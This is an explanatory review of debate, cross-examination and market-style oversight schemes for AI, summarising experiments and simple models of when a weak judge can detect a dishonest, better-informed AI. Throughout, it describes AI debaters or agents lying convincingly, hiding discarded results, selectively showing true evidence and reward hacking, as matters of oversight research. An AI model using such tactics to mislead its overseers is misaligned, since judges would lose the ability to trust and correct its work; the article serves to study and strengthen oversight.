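# Debate, Cross-Examination and Market-Style Oversight When One Side Knows Far More

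## The three schemes and the ways in which one side can know more

Scalable oversight is the problem of supervising an AI system whose work the supervisor cannot fully check. Developers commonly train language models on human feedback. People rate the model's answers, and training makes the model more likely to give answers that rate well. A rating can be no better than the rater's understanding of the answer. In the Google DeepMind safety plan *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security*, Shah, Irpan and colleagues (2025) expect supervision to become harder as the gap between system and overseer widens, and they plan to use AI systems for part of the oversight.

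*How to Have a Sensitive Debate* (2026) gives an ordinary example of the difficulty. An AI agent running a research project could compute hundreds of statistics on different subgroups in its data and then pick the most surprising one to analyse. Every figure in the write-up might be right, but the fault lies in the hundreds of figures the agent left out, which a reader cannot see. Pallavi Sudhir and Tran-Thanh (2026), in *Extrapolating Volition with Recursive Information Markets*, treat this as the problem economists call information asymmetry. The seller of a used car knows its faults and the buyer does not, so the buyer's offer reflects only what the buyer can see.

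One approach is to bring in a second party that knows as much as the first and gains by exposing its errors. *AI safety via debate* (Irving, Christiano and Amodei, 2018) illustrates this with the board game Go. A novice cannot tell whether a move by AlphaZero, a superhuman Go program, is good, but can have a second copy of AlphaZero reply, let the two play to the end, and count the score.

### Debate, cross-examination and markets

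In debate, as Irving and colleagues proposed it, two AI debaters argue before a judge, who is a person or a weaker model that knows less than they do. Both debaters state their answers to a question, then take turns making short statements up to a fixed limit. The judge picks a winner from the transcript, and one side's win is the other's loss. In the paper's example, the question is where to go on holiday, and Alice answers Alaska while Bob answers Bali. Alice objects that the traveller's passport will not arrive in time for Bali, and Bob replies that an expedited passport takes only two weeks. The judge sees a single line of argument rather than a full list of considerations, and relies on each debater to steer that line towards the other's weakest point. The original rules let both debaters defend the same answer. Experimenters usually assign opposite answers, so that one debater has to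 argue for a falsehood, and they often compare the result with *consultancy*, in which a single party that may be wrong argues to the judge without an opponent.

Cross-examination lets one side question the other and use the answers against it. When the opponent is software, the examiner can question an earlier copy of it, saved before the argument took its present turn. Unlike a human witness, that copy has no memory of the later testimony and cannot adapt its answers to it. Suppose a debater uses a word in one sense to make the first step of an argument true and in another to make the second step follow. If the examiner asks the saved copy what the word meant, the copy cannot pick whichever sense is convenient, because it has no record of which step is now under attack.

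Market-style oversight replaces the contest between two advocates with a price. Hubinger (2020), in *AI safety via market making*, proposes training two models. The first predicts what a person will believe about a question after hearing all the arguments. The second writes an argument meant to shift that prediction, and is rewarded more the further the prediction moves. The two repeat this until the prediction settles, and the developers then keep the predictor and discard the arguer. The predictor is like a market maker, a dealer who quotes a price at which others may trade, and the arguer is like a trader who profits whenever the price is wrong. Once no further argument can move the prediction, it should already reflect everything the arguer could have raised. Hubinger concedes that it may settle in the wrong place if people find some false arguments more convincing than the true ones.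 *From Competition to Coordination* (2025) presents market making among language models as an alternative to debate. Pallavi Sudhir and Tran-Thanh study a different kind of market, in which sellers offer pieces of information and a language model inspects each piece for the buyer before paying.

Debate has also been used in training. Kenton and colleagues (2026), in *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, found that, compared with training on another model's feedback alone, it reduced reward hacking, in which a model scores well without doing what the score is supposed to measure.

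### A lie and the opponent who must refute it

Irving and colleagues rest their proposal on the claim that "it is harder to lie than to refute a lie." They say this is an empirical claim that may be true in some settings and false in others. They hope that, where it is true, both debaters will try to tell the truth as convincingly as they can in every equilibrium of the game, meaning every pair of strategies where neither debater would gain by changing their own.

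The paper's example of counting prime numbers shows why refuting might be easy. Alice states how many primes lie below some enormous number, too many for the judge to count in the time available. She must also state how many lie in the lower half of the range. If her total is wrong, the count for at least one half is wrong too, and Bob says which. Alice then states the count for half of that half, and so on, until the two disagree about a single number. The judge can test that number, and so settles the dispute with a few additions and one test. In complexity theory, a judge limited to polynomial time can settle any problem in the class PSPACE (roughly, anything a computer can solve with a modest amount of memory) if both debaters play perfectly. A judge who checks the evidence of a single party can settle only problems in the class NP, where each correct answer comes with a short proof.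 The paper presents this as an analogy, since no trained model plays perfectly.

At every step of the prime example, Bob has to know which half is wrong. The claim about lying assumes an opponent who can refute the lie, as "AI Safety via Debate" (2018) acknowledges. If Alice is much stronger than Bob, she may be able to lie in ways he cannot answer, so the paper suggests running both debaters from the same trained model. Two such copies have equal skill but not necessarily equal information, because one may have read a file or done work that the other has never seen.

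Knowing the truth may not be enough either. *(When) Is Truth-telling Favored in AI Debate?* (2019) gives a simple case in which the question is whether K facts all hold, and they do. To prove it, the honest debater has to reveal all K facts. If the dishonest debater simply doesn't help and the debate ends after fewer than K disclosures, the proof stays incomplete. In its 2025 research agenda, the alignment team at the UK's AI Security Institute (UK AISI) warned of a harsher version, in which honesty is intractably harder than deception because the liar can build an argument whose flaw nobody can find in a reasonable time.

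### Who knows more than whom

Debaters usually know more than the judge, and the schemes are meant to bridge this gap. Researchers can create it at will. Irving and colleagues recommended replacing "thinks better" with "knows more". In their own small trial, two debating programs saw a handwritten digit, while the judge, an image classifier, saw only the few pixels they revealed. With six pixels, the judge was right 88.9% of the time, compared with 59.4% when the pixels were random. In *Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts*, Michael and colleagues (2023) created the same gap by hiding a text from human judges. In both designs, the debaters share the information the judge lacks, so when one lies, the other knows.

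One debater may also know more than the other. Young (2026), in *Knowledge Divergence and the Value of Debate for Scalable Oversight*, distinguishes three cases: both debaters have the same knowledge, only one knows the better answer, or each knows part of it. In Young's model, a debate between two systems with identical knowledge achieves nothing that a single system could not achieve by criticising its own output. A difference in knowledge is therefore a reason to include a second debater, but it can also leave one debater unable to rebut the other's lie.

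A system can also know things about its own work or conduct that nobody else knows, such as which tests it ran and dropped, or whether it believes the answer it gave. Shah and colleagues include among their examples of misalignment a system whose confident answers withstand human scrutiny even though the system knows they are incorrect. A second copy of the system does not automatically share this knowledge. In the case of the hundreds of statistics, a copy that reads only the finished write-up is in nearly the same position as the judge. It may guess that the first copy searched for a favorable result, since it might have done so itself, but it cannot point to the discarded results unless somebody gives it the logs.

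### Missing facts, weaker reasoning and cheap talk

Private information (facts that one participant has and another cannot observe) is a different obstacle from a capability gap (a difference in reasoning skill). A judge could in principle read a missing document, but a judge who has every document may still decide wrongly if they cannot follow the argument.

Experiments on debate often hide a text from the judge as a stand-in for a gap in capability. Arnesen and colleagues (2024), in *Training Language Models to Win Debates with Self-Play Improves Judge Accuracy*, say that they created their capability gap by letting only the debaters see the full story. Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026), in *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, gave the debaters no hidden text. They used a strong model on both sides and non-expert people or weaker models as judges,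 reasoning that superior capability includes things like persuasive skill, which hiding a text does not reproduce. The people's judgments improved, and the weaker models' mostly did not. An experiment with invented countries, *limited verification can hurt debate oversight*, varies the two gaps separately by changing the size of the judge model and the number of factual questions it may ask. A good result with a hidden text is therefore fairly direct evidence that debate helps a judge who lacks facts, but weaker evidence that it helps a judge who is less capable than the debaters.

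It also matters whether the parties give the judge verifiable evidence or cheap talk. Verifiable evidence is a statement that a party can withhold but cannot fake, such as a quotation that software has checked against the source. Cheap talk is a claim that takes no effort to make and that nobody can check, such as "I ran the test and it passed." The 2018 proposal depends on verifiable evidence. Irving and colleagues note that two debaters cannot usefully argue over whether a coin landed heads or tails if nobody reveals the coin. When evidence is verifiable, a sceptical judge can also learn from silence by asking why a party with favourable evidence has not shown it.

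Verifiable evidence can still mislead when one side chooses what to show. Pallavi Sudhir and Tran-Thanh describe a buyer who puts the chance of an event at 10%. One true piece of information raises the estimate to 40%, and a second true piece lowers it to 20%. A seller paid according to how valuable the information looks to the buyer on inspection earns more by showing only the first piece. Framing can also mislead. *When Honesty is Not Enough in AI Debate* (2026) argues that a debate can reach the correct verdict through accurate statements and still leave the judge with a slanted picture of the surrounding issues.

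How the judge uses an unchecked criticism is just as important. *When does debate help a weak judge?* recommends finding out whether the critic classifies answers better than the judge does, and whether the judge treats the criticism as something to verify or simply believes it, before relying on debate to label training data. A judge who simply believes the critic still has the problem of trust, because they now depend on the critic's honesty instead of that of the party who gave the answer.

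### The chance of refutation

*Economic Theory and Game Theory*, a page of the research agenda for UK AISI's Alignment Project, suggests using economic models of cheap talk, verifiable disclosure and persuasion to study how AI systems choose what to reveal. One open problem it lists is how these choices interact with debate: "Under what assumptions do these protocols fail?" An invented example with one unknown gives a first idea of the answer.

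A party tells the judge that some claim is true. Before hearing anything else, the judge gives the claim a probability p of being true. Parties with a true claim make it, and liars always make it as well, so hearing it tells the judge nothing. An opponent then has a chance to reply. True claims survive. A false claim meets a refutation that the judge can recognise with probability d, the *chance of refutation*, and otherwise it survives too. Surviving claims thus come from two sources, true ones with weight p and false ones with weight (1 − p)(1 − d), and by Bayes' rule the judge should believe an unrefuted claim with probability

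p / (p + (1 − p)(1 − d)).

For a claim that starts at even odds, p = 0.5, the results are:

| Chance of refutation d | Belief that an unrefuted claim deserves | Verdicts that are right if the judge accepts every unrefuted claim |
|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 0.91 | 95% |
| 0.5 | 0.67 | 75% |
| 0.1 | 0.53 | 55% |

All the gaps described above affect d. It falls when the opponent lacks the relevant file, when the opponent knows of the flaw but cannot prove it in the time allowed, or when the judge cannot recognise a sound refutation. These cases look the same to the judge because nobody has objected.

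The danger is greatest when the judge has the wrong figure for d. Suppose the true value is 0.1 and the judge assumes 0.9, perhaps because debates on easier questions went well. Out of 1,000 claims, 500 are false and the opponent refutes 50 of them, leaving 950 unrefuted. The judge expects about 9% of these to be false, but 450 are, or 47%. This is the first kind of breakdown, *a misled judge*, in which the procedure makes the judge confident but not accurate. The damage compounds in training, because each verdict serves as a reward and nine out of ten false claims would be rewarded.

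A judge who knows that d is 0.1 avoids this mistake and moves only from 0.50 to 0.53. This is an *uninformative procedure*. The supervisor wastes effort and learns almost nothing, but gets no false assurance, and if they notice, they can look for another method or decline to use the answer. Irving and colleagues make the same distinction when they call honest ignorance fine and successful lies potentially disastrous. Both breakdowns can occur with the same debaters and the same transcript, depending on whether the judge has a sound estimate of d, which the transcript alone does not supply.

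The natural fix for a low d is to punish refuted claims more heavily, but this can cause a third breakdown, *participants who withdraw*. Suppose a party gains 1 when the judge accepts its claim and loses L when the judge sees it refuted. Lying then has a negative expected gain once L exceeds (1 − d)/d, which is 0.11 when d is 0.9 but 9 when d is 0.1. Now suppose that true claims don't always survive, and that the judge wrongly accepts a refutation of a true claim with probability e. With a penalty of 9, an honest expert's expected gain is 1 − 10e, which is negative when e is above 0.1. An honest expert with a choice would then say nothing. The judge can also withdraw, if a gain of five percentage points isn't worth the time and effort of hearing the parties, and a market dealer who keeps losing money to better-informed traders can stop quoting a price.

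## Debates over a text the judge cannot read

Much of the evidence that debate helps an uninformed judge comes from one reading test, QuALITY, which consists of multiple-choice questions about long documents, many of them science-fiction stories of about 5,000 words. Experimenters give the document to two debaters but not to the judge, who has to choose an answer based on what the debaters write and quote.

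### How the experiment runs

Each question in QuALITY has four possible answers, and the experimenters keep only the correct one and the wrong one that earlier readers found most tempting. They favour questions that most people got wrong after 45 seconds with the story and everyone got right with unlimited time. The stories are obscure fiction, so general knowledge helps little. In *Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts*, by Michael and colleagues, judges began 91% of debates by giving each answer a 45% to 55% chance of being correct.

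Each debater receives the story and one answer to defend. In every round, a debater writes a short argument and can quote the story. Software marks a quotation as verified if its words match the story, and the judge knows what the mark means. After the last round, the judge picks an answer and usually gives a level of confidence. Michael and colleagues allowed 750 characters per turn, including up to 250 of quotation, so a full round could reveal at most about 1.8% of an average story.

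In consultancy, a single consultant argues for an assigned answer, which is correct half the time. The judge can usually ask questions, and the consultant often gets twice as much space as a debater so that the judge reads about as much text as in a debate.

*Training Language Models to Win Debates with Self-Play Improves Judge Accuracy* includes a debate about why a family is travelling together. The two possible answers are that they are missionaries who want to colonise planets and that they hope to make money. One debater quotes a character who looks forward to a large community and many babies. The other quotes the grandfather, who boasts of having made a hundred million dollars. Both quotations are genuine, and the judge has to work out which bears on the question.

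### Two null results and the gains that followed

The first experiments let judges see some of the story. Parrish, Trivedi and colleagues (2022), in *Single-Turn Debate Does Not Help Humans Answer Hard Reading-Comprehension Questions*, hired 14 experienced writers to argue for right and wrong answers and to pick supporting passages. The judges were 194 online workers, who had 90 seconds per question to skim the story and answer. Some saw only the story, some also saw the chosen passages, and some saw the passages and the arguments. For about half of the questions, the wrong answer had tempted both hurried and careful readers. On these, adding the passages raised accuracy from 68.0% to 73.3%, but adding the arguments as well did not raise it further (71.7%). In a follow-up survey, about a quarter of the workers said they mistrusted the arguments.

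One possible reason was that neither writer had answered the other. Parrish, Trivedi and colleagues (2022), in *Two-Turn Debate Doesn't Help Humans Answer Hard Reading Comprehension Questions*, therefore added a round of counter-arguments, kept only the 16 best judges from a pilot, and gave them up to five minutes per judgment. Judges who saw the story and the passages answered correctly 74.8% of the time, compared with 72.2% for those who also read the arguments and counter-arguments. The remaining answers were wrong or abstentions. With a stronger incentive to abstain when unsure, accuracy fell to 66.7% and 64.7% respectively. Neither difference between the groups was statistically significant.

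Michael and colleagues then gave the judge no access to the story and recruited better debaters. Twelve of their 19 participants belonged to New York University's debate team. The judge could question the debaters and decide when to stop, but lost a few points for each extra round. Accuracy was 84% over 154 debates and 74% over 96 consultancies, against an estimated ceiling of 92.5%. The two conditions only partly overlapped in time, because the team did not develop consultancy until June 2023, four months after the debates began.

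When GPT-4 replaced the human debaters, debate lost its advantage over consultancy, with judges answering correctly 78% of the time in debates and 80% in consultancies. GPT-4 was less convincing than humans when arguing for the wrong answer. Judges were right 87% of the time when the dishonest consultant was GPT-4, compared with 60% when it was a human.

The first clear gains with AI debaters came in 2024, in *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers* (Khan, Hughes and colleagues). GPT-4-Turbo wrote 16 versions of each argument, and a second model chose the one most likely to persuade. Debates ran for three rounds. Human judges were right 88% of the time after a debate, 78% after a consultancy and 60% with only the question and answers. For model judges the figures were 76%, 54% and 48%. A model that could read the story scored 92.5%, so debate closed about 60% of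 the gap between a model judge with only the question and answers and a model with the story.

In the same experiments, the judge became more accurate as Khan and colleagues made the debaters more persuasive, because persuasiveness helped the honest side more, but less accurate as they made consultants more persuasive. This trend matters more for stronger systems, but all these models had been through training that encourages honesty, and Khan and colleagues leave open whether the result would hold for deceptive ones.

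*On scalable oversight with weak LLMs judging strong LLMs* (Kenton, Siegel and colleagues, 2024) repeated the comparison on QuALITY and two other tasks with a text hidden from the judge. One used yes-or-no questions about Wikipedia articles, and the other used hard science questions with an expert's explanation that only the debaters received. Three of the four judge models did better with debate than with consultancy or with no help. The weakest, Gemma 7B, did no better with debate than with no help. Judges were again more accurate when the debaters were stronger, but the effect was smaller than Khan and colleagues had found.

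All of these debaters were following prompts, but Arnesen and colleagues trained theirs. They had copies of Llama 3 8B, a small open model, debate each other, and rewarded speeches that raised the judge's confidence in the speaker's answer. The judge was a version of GPT-4-Turbo they had tuned on earlier human verdicts. On 433 test questions, training raised the judge's accuracy by 4 percentage points, although nobody told the debaters which answers were correct. The trained debaters quoted nearly twice as much of the story as before. Consultants trained the same way quoted less, repeated themselves more, and left the judge no more accurate. The consultants' persuasive habits also carried over poorly to a different judge model, which suggests they had partly learned the quirks of the first one.

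Later work has added more about the judge than about the debaters. *Scaling Laws For Scalable Oversight* (2025) based its debates on those of Kenton and colleagues and used models of widely varying general ability. On QuALITY, more capable judges did better, even against very persuasive debaters. This fits with the failure of Gemma 7B, since a judge that lacks only the text still has to reason about two conflicting accounts of it.

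### Why the early experiments found no benefit

Michael and colleagues suggested three reasons why their result differed from the earlier ones: their debates could run longer, their judges could ask questions, and their judges could not skim the story.

Later experiments offer little support for the first two. Khan and colleagues ran debates of up to six rounds and found that extra rounds did not improve accuracy, and weaker judges became less accurate after the second. Kenton and colleagues found no significant difference between one round and three. Human judges in Khan and colleagues' study were equally accurate whether they could question the debaters or only read a finished transcript. But all these results come from debates between AIs, which may make poor use of a second chance to argue. In the human debates of 2023, a quarter of the wrong verdicts came from judges who had stopped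 after a single round, before either side could expose a lie.

The debaters' skill matters, but it doesn't explain everything either. When Khan and colleagues used weaker models as debaters, human judges were less accurate. But debate beat consultancy even in their first pilot with human judges, which used GPT-4 with the same 32,000-token context window as Michael and colleagues had used and didn't select among 16 drafts. Prompts and the choice of questions may account for some of the difference between the two studies' results. The 2022 arguments weren't obviously bad, either. In the two-turn experiment, readers who checked a sample rated them above 7 out of 10 on average.

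The choice of comparison probably explains more. The 2022 experiments tested whether arguments help a judge who already has well-chosen passages and a brief look at the story. The later ones tested whether arguments and passages together help a judge who has neither, or who has heard only one side. Khan and colleagues also ran something close to the earlier comparison, with a model as judge. The judge was more accurate when debaters could only quote than when they could also argue, because free argument gave the dishonest side more room to persuade. On this reading, the null results and the gains are compatible, because passages picked by two opposed readers help a great deal, while the arguments around them help little or do harm.

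### What a verified quotation adds

Without quotations, a debater with the wrong answer could make up a different story in which that answer is right, and the judge could not tell. In Khan and colleagues' test, accuracy fell in both debate and consultancy when the parties could argue but not quote. The quotation tool lets the judge verify some of the information that only the debaters can see.

Checking that quotes are genuine is not enough, though, if only one party chooses them. Human consultants in the 2023 study quoted more new text per round than the two debaters did together, and over a whole session they revealed 5.8% of the story on average, against 3.5% in debates. Judges still made more mistakes with consultants than with debaters.

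Khan and colleagues read all 161 wrong verdicts in their main human test. In 74% of the failed consultancies, the judge had been unable to get the key evidence out of a dishonest consultant. Judges asked for contrary passages, but when none appeared, they could not tell whether the consultant was hiding one or none existed. In debate, the opponent has read the same story and gains by producing the missing passage. In 67% of the failed debates, the honest debater had quoted badly, often overlooking a passage that would have settled the matter.

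This gives the opponent a good chance of refuting a wrong answer in QuALITY debates. Because of how the questions were selected, something in the story probably counts against the wrong answer. The opponent can read the whole story, and software confirms to the judge that any passage the opponent quotes is really in it.

Even here, a match proves only that the words occur in the story, not what they mean in context, as the case of the travelling family illustrates. Khan and colleagues judged that the right answer was hard to prove with quotations in 26% of the failed debates and depended on large inferences beyond the text in 14%. Model judges sometimes believed quotations that the software had marked as unverified, despite instructions not to.

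Kenton and colleagues doubt that human overseers of advanced AI will have a tool as convenient as a quotation checker. Khan and colleagues expect useful debates to rest on evidence that suits the subject, such as experimental data in physics, but they also point to knowledge that a model has absorbed in training and cannot cite. A quotation checker cannot verify that kind of knowledge.

### The dispute over consultancy

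How impressive debate looks depends heavily on what it is compared with. Michael and colleagues designed consultancy as a worst case of training on human feedback, in which the person giving feedback cannot tell true answers from false ones and the model has learned to sound right. Consultancy also resembles everyday use. *Human-LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* (2026) points out that people often have to decide whether to accept a single model's answer, with nobody arguing the other side.

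Kenton and colleagues nevertheless call consultancy a weak baseline, since the consultant argues for the wrong answer half the time. This almost guarantees that a trusting judge does badly. According to Arnesen and colleagues, the model judge in Khan and colleagues' study agreed with the strongest consultants more than 90% of the time. A judge that agrees exactly 90% of the time can at best accept every correct answer and 80% of the wrong ones. It would then be right in every case where the consultant argues for the correct answer and in 20% of the others, or 60% overall. Consultancy's score of 54% is therefore low partly because the judge was gullible.

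Arnesen and colleagues tuned their judge to be less trusting and added two stronger comparisons. In *ensembled consultancy*, the judge scores a separate consultancy for each answer, and the experimenters average the results. In *double consultancy*, the judge reads both consultants together, but neither consultant sees what the other wrote. The table gives the judge's accuracy in each format. The last two columns split the questions by whether an early version of the debater model would have chosen to defend the right answer.

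| Format | All questions | Debater model would choose correctly | Debater model would choose wrongly |
|---|---|---|---|
| Single consultancy | 68% | 73.5% | 56.7% |
| Ensembled consultancy | 72% | 79.2% | 59.3% |
| Double consultancy | 75% | 82.2% | 62.0% |
| Debate | 77% | 82.5% | 65.7% |

Of the nine points between single consultancy and debate, seven come from hearing a case for each answer and comparing the two, and at most two come from the debaters' replies to each other. One-turn debates, which leave no room for a reply, were as accurate as two-turn debates. These results fit poorly with the original theory, in which a liar loses because the opponent refutes the lie. Here the liar seems to lose mainly because the other side has better passages to show. The gap between double consultancy and debate is wider on questions the model would have got wrong, so refutation may matter more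 when the material is difficult, but a difference of a few points is weak evidence.

Another criticism is that a coin toss decides which side the consultant takes, whereas a real assistant usually tries to give the right answer. Kenton and colleagues examined *open consultancy*, in which the consultant argues for the answer it would itself choose, and *open debate*, in which one debater argues for its own choice and the other must oppose it. On the hidden-text tasks, the model chose correctly 88% of the time, and judges were more accurate overall with open consultancy than with open debate. But when the model chose wrongly, judges noticed far more often with open debate.

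Which format is better then depends on how often the stronger model is wrong. Suppose, with invented figures, that a judge who hears only a consultant accepts 95% of correct answers and rejects 20% of wrong ones, while a judge who hears a debate accepts 85% and rejects 60%. If the model is right 88% of the time, consultancy gives 86% accuracy and debate gives 82%. If the model is right 70% of the time, consultancy gives 72.5% and debate gives 77.5%. The two formats are equally accurate when the model is right 80% of the time. Overall accuracy is also a questionable target for oversight, because the cases where the stronger model is wrong matter most.

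Recent work on persuasion gives some reason to worry about a lone adviser. *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?* (2026) found that AI persuaders were as effective for false claims as for true ones when listeners had little confidence in their own answer. False claims were at a disadvantage only when listeners were already confident of the truth. The study didn't involve a hidden story, but a QuALITY judge starts out similarly unsure, near 50%.

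*A Benchmark for Scalable Oversight Protocols* (2025) argues that the comparison with a judge who gets no help makes almost any method that passes on some of the text look good, because that judge has seen less information than one who reads a debate full of quotations. The paper proposes instead measuring how much better an agent does by arguing for the truth than for a falsehood, using the log of the odds the judge gives the right answer. A judge who ends at 80% for the right answer gives honesty an advantage of ln(0.8/0.2), or about 1.4, while a judge at 50% gives it none. This measure is more relevant to training, because a model in training responds to the difference in reward between honest and dishonest arguments.

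### What the results imply for extreme asymmetry

One objection to all these experiments is that hiding a text from the judge leaves the judge's reasoning intact. Kenton and colleagues argue that experiments should also reproduce gaps in mathematics, logic and other skills.

Khan and colleagues give practical reasons for hiding the text from the judge. A judge who has the text can ignore the debate and work out the answer alone, which makes it hard to see what the debate contributed. Hiding the text forces the judge to rely on the debaters. It also lets experimenters use the most capable model available as the judge, so failures are less likely to come from poor reading of the transcript. The design therefore isolates the effect of the judge's missing information.

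Every judge that Kenton and colleagues tested on the hidden-text tasks, including the weakest, did best when it was given the article. An overseer who can have the document should therefore read it. Debate over a hidden text is useful when the material is too long, too technical or too confidential to hand over. If the material is too long or too technical, the judge may also have trouble reasoning about it.

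For a supervisor facing a party with unique knowledge, the more serious limitation is that the two debaters have the same information by design. This is easy to overlook because the judge's disadvantage is so large. A judge who reaches 84% accuracy after seeing 3.5% of a story appears to have overcome an extreme asymmetry, but only the one between the judge and the debaters.

If the honest debater's copy were missing a chapter, the dishonest debater could quote from that chapter and the software would verify every word. The honest debater could not say what comes before or after the quotation, or whether a later page reverses its meaning, and so would have almost no chance of refuting claims about the chapter. The judge would see the same format and verification marks as before. The QuALITY results don't show how far accuracy would fall, because none of these experiments varied how much of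 the story each debater had.

Two debaters with access to the same text may not know it equally well. Honest debaters often missed the decisive passage in stories of a few thousand words, and they would presumably miss more in a large code base or a scientific literature. A dishonest debater who knew where the damaging passage was would then have an advantage.

If the second debater has not read the story, the debate is close to a consultancy. That debater can ask questions and point out contradictions, but judges in the 2023 experiment's consultancies could already do both, and dishonest human consultants still won 40% of the time. That figure is probably a better starting estimate for extreme asymmetry than the 16% error rate of the debates. However, it comes from short stories and from judges who knew that the consultant had an even chance of defending the wrong answer.

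## Debates in which the judge can check part of the material

An overseer who cannot read a whole code base or scientific literature can usually still look up a few facts in it. In the April 2026 experiment with invented countries, judges made more mistakes when they could check a few facts than when they could check none, even though any single check might have exposed a lie.

### A few questions to an oracle

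The experimenter had a language model write page-length descriptions of three fictional worlds and 106 questions about them. Each question had a correct answer and a plausible wrong one, and answering it required combining several facts. One question was whether a blockade left a trading league stronger or weaker than its rival. The correct answer was "stronger", because the blockade led the league to smelt iron, its iron output overtook its old bronze output, and the rival lost 60% of its toll revenue.

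Two copies of Llama 3.3 70B, an open model, read the description and debated for three rounds. The judge was either a third copy or the much smaller Llama 3 8B. After reading the debate transcript, the judge could ask an oracle whether the description supported a specific claim. The oracle, another copy of the 70B model that could see the description, answered "yes", "no" or "not addressed". The table shows how often the dishonest debater won.

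| Judge | No questions | 1 question | 2 questions | 5 questions | 20 questions |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 70B | 1.9% | 8.8% | 9.4% | 5.3% | 0.0% |
| Llama 8B | 18.6% | 21.4% | 26.1% | 23.0% | no data |

Each figure comes from 318 debates, except the one for 20 questions, which comes from 39. With only 39 debates, a result of zero is compatible with a true rate of up to about 7%, so it doesn't show that 20 questions are better than none. There is no 20-question figure for the 8B judge because long exchanges with the oracle overflowed its context window. The rises at one and two questions are well beyond chance for the 70B judge but less certain for the 8B judge.

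The experimenter then read the debates that a judge had decided correctly without questions but wrongly with them. In about 60% of the 70B judge's new mistakes, the judge had asked about a true or nearly true statement by the honest debater, and the oracle had called it false. In one case the judge asked whether the text stated that a government had paid a penalty "without dispute". The text mentions the payment but not whether anyone disputed it. The oracle should have answered "not addressed" but answered "no", which weakened the honest debater's case.

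In about 80% of the 8B judge's new mistakes, the judge picked a true but irrelevant statement by the dishonest debater, the oracle confirmed it, and the judge concluded that the dishonest debater had the better case. This is a reasoning error, because a confirmed fact should move a judge only if it is more likely under one answer than under the other. A debater who has read the description can always find true sentences to repeat.

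The experimenter concedes that the oracle's errors reflect a flaw in the design more than a weakness of debate, but they don't explain all of the judge's extra mistakes. Even if a perfect oracle had prevented 60% of the extra mistakes the 70B judge made when it asked two questions, the dishonest debater would still have won roughly 5% of debates, compared with 1.9% when the judge asked none. Real fact-checks also contain errors, and people misread them too.

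The judge's ability mattered much more than its access to facts. With no questions allowed, replacing the 8B judge with the 70B judge cut the dishonest debater's win rate from 18.6% to 1.9%. No number of questions produced a similar drop with the 8B judge.

Surprisingly, a judge who knows nothing about a world and can check nothing is right 98% of the time, probably because the dishonest debaters did not try very hard to lie. In a sample debate about the blockade, the dishonest debater admits that iron output overtook bronze but calls the fact misleading. Neither side disputes the decisive facts, so the judge only has to weigh them. If the dishonest debater had denied the figures, the judge would have had only one debater's word against the other's, and a few questions to the oracle might have been much more useful.

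### Who chooses what to check

In this experiment, the judge chose the questions alone, after the debaters had finished. In theoretical work on debate, the opponent usually makes that choice. *Debate is efficient with your time* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues, 2026) calculates how many bits of a debate a judge must read to reach the right verdict. In one of its constructions, Alice writes down the result of every step in a long computation, and Bob points to one step that he says is wrong. The judge reads Bob's pointer, Alice's result for that step and the two inputs to it. If the computation has m elementary steps, this takes log₂(m) + 3 bits, or about 23 bits for a million steps.

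As in the example of counting primes, this works only if Bob knows where the error is. Brown-Cohen and colleagues assume that debaters have unlimited ability and so always know. If only one of a million steps were wrong, a judge who had to guess which to inspect would almost never find it.

Random checks can work when an argument can survive some errors. In an example from *How to Have a Sensitive Debate*, a claim counts as true if most of the papers in a field support it, and Alice says that two thirds do. If the claim is false, at most half of the papers really support it, so she has misreported at least a sixth of all the papers, or at least a quarter of those on her list of supporters. Bob therefore has at least a one-in-four chance of catching her with one random pick, and about a 94% chance with ten. If Alice instead says that 50 papers out of 99 support the claim, one misreported paper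 can reverse the result, and a random pick may have only a 2% chance of finding it. The paper's protocol lets Bob win by showing that Alice's argument is this fragile.

Both results rely on a rule, fixed in advance, for how the small claims determine the answer. The debates about invented worlds had no such rule, so a confirmed statement had no set weight and the judge could give it too much.

### A critic who has to be better than the judge

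Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal (2026), in *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models*, tested debate when the judge sees the whole problem and the whole solution. A strong model, the proposer, proposes a solution to a programming problem or a visual puzzle about coloured grids. Another instance of the same model, the critic, says whether it agrees with the solution and why. Both then write a rebuttal, and the judge, a weaker model, decides whether the solution is correct. The comparison condition, open consultancy, uses the same proposer but no critic.

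The programming set had 976 problems and the puzzle set 120. Elasky and colleagues scored the judges by macro-F1, which ranges from 0 to 1. For correct and incorrect solutions separately, it combines the share that the judge identifies with the share of its verdicts of that kind that are right, then averages the two results. The table shows how much debate raised this score over consultancy, in hundredths. The last two columns give the share of correct verdicts in which the judge worked through the problem itself instead of summarising what the participants had written.

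| Debaters and judge | Task | Gain from debate | Judge checks, consultancy | Judge checks, debate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-122B, Qwen3.5-35B | Code | +14.0 | 99% | 98% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro, Gemini 3 Flash | Puzzles | +14.0 | 88% | 91% |
| Opus 4.6, Opus 4.5 | Puzzles | +15.7 | 100% | 100% |
| gpt-oss-120B, gpt-oss-20B | Code | +1.4 | 82% | 31% |
| Qwen3.5-35B, Qwen3-4B | Code | −0.2 | 67% | 53% |

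The last two gains are not statistically significant, and the first fell to 7.3 when the team gave the judge a simpler prompt.

Elasky and colleagues attribute the pattern to two conditions. The critic must be better at telling correct solutions from incorrect ones than the judge is when it sees only the solution, and the judge must treat the criticism as a claim to check. Both conditions held in the three successful pairings and failed in the other two. In those two, the critic and judge were about equally good at judging solutions, and the judge did less checking of its own when it had a critic.

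Debate helps only if the critic is more skilled than the judge. Whether the critic is more skilled than the proposer doesn't explain when debate helps, since the strong model was better at verifying solutions than at producing them in every pairing, including those in which debate achieved nothing.

Where debate helped, the share of wrong solutions that judges approved fell by 7 to 10 percentage points, and they rejected correct ones about as often as before. Nearly all of the benefit came from the critic's opening statement. Without the rebuttals, judges in the successful pairings reached the same verdict 94% to 99% of the time.

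In an online discussion of the paper, one researcher objected that macro-F1 gives higher scores to judges whose verdicts are balanced. The objection is sound in principle. If half the solutions are correct, a judge who approves half of them at random scores 0.50, while one who approves 90% at random scores about 0.40. Consultancy makes judges approve more often, which alone could lower its score. The team replied with a measure that is zero for any judge who guesses, and the gains remained. Plain accuracy also rose, by between 7.6 and 10.9 points in the three successful pairings.

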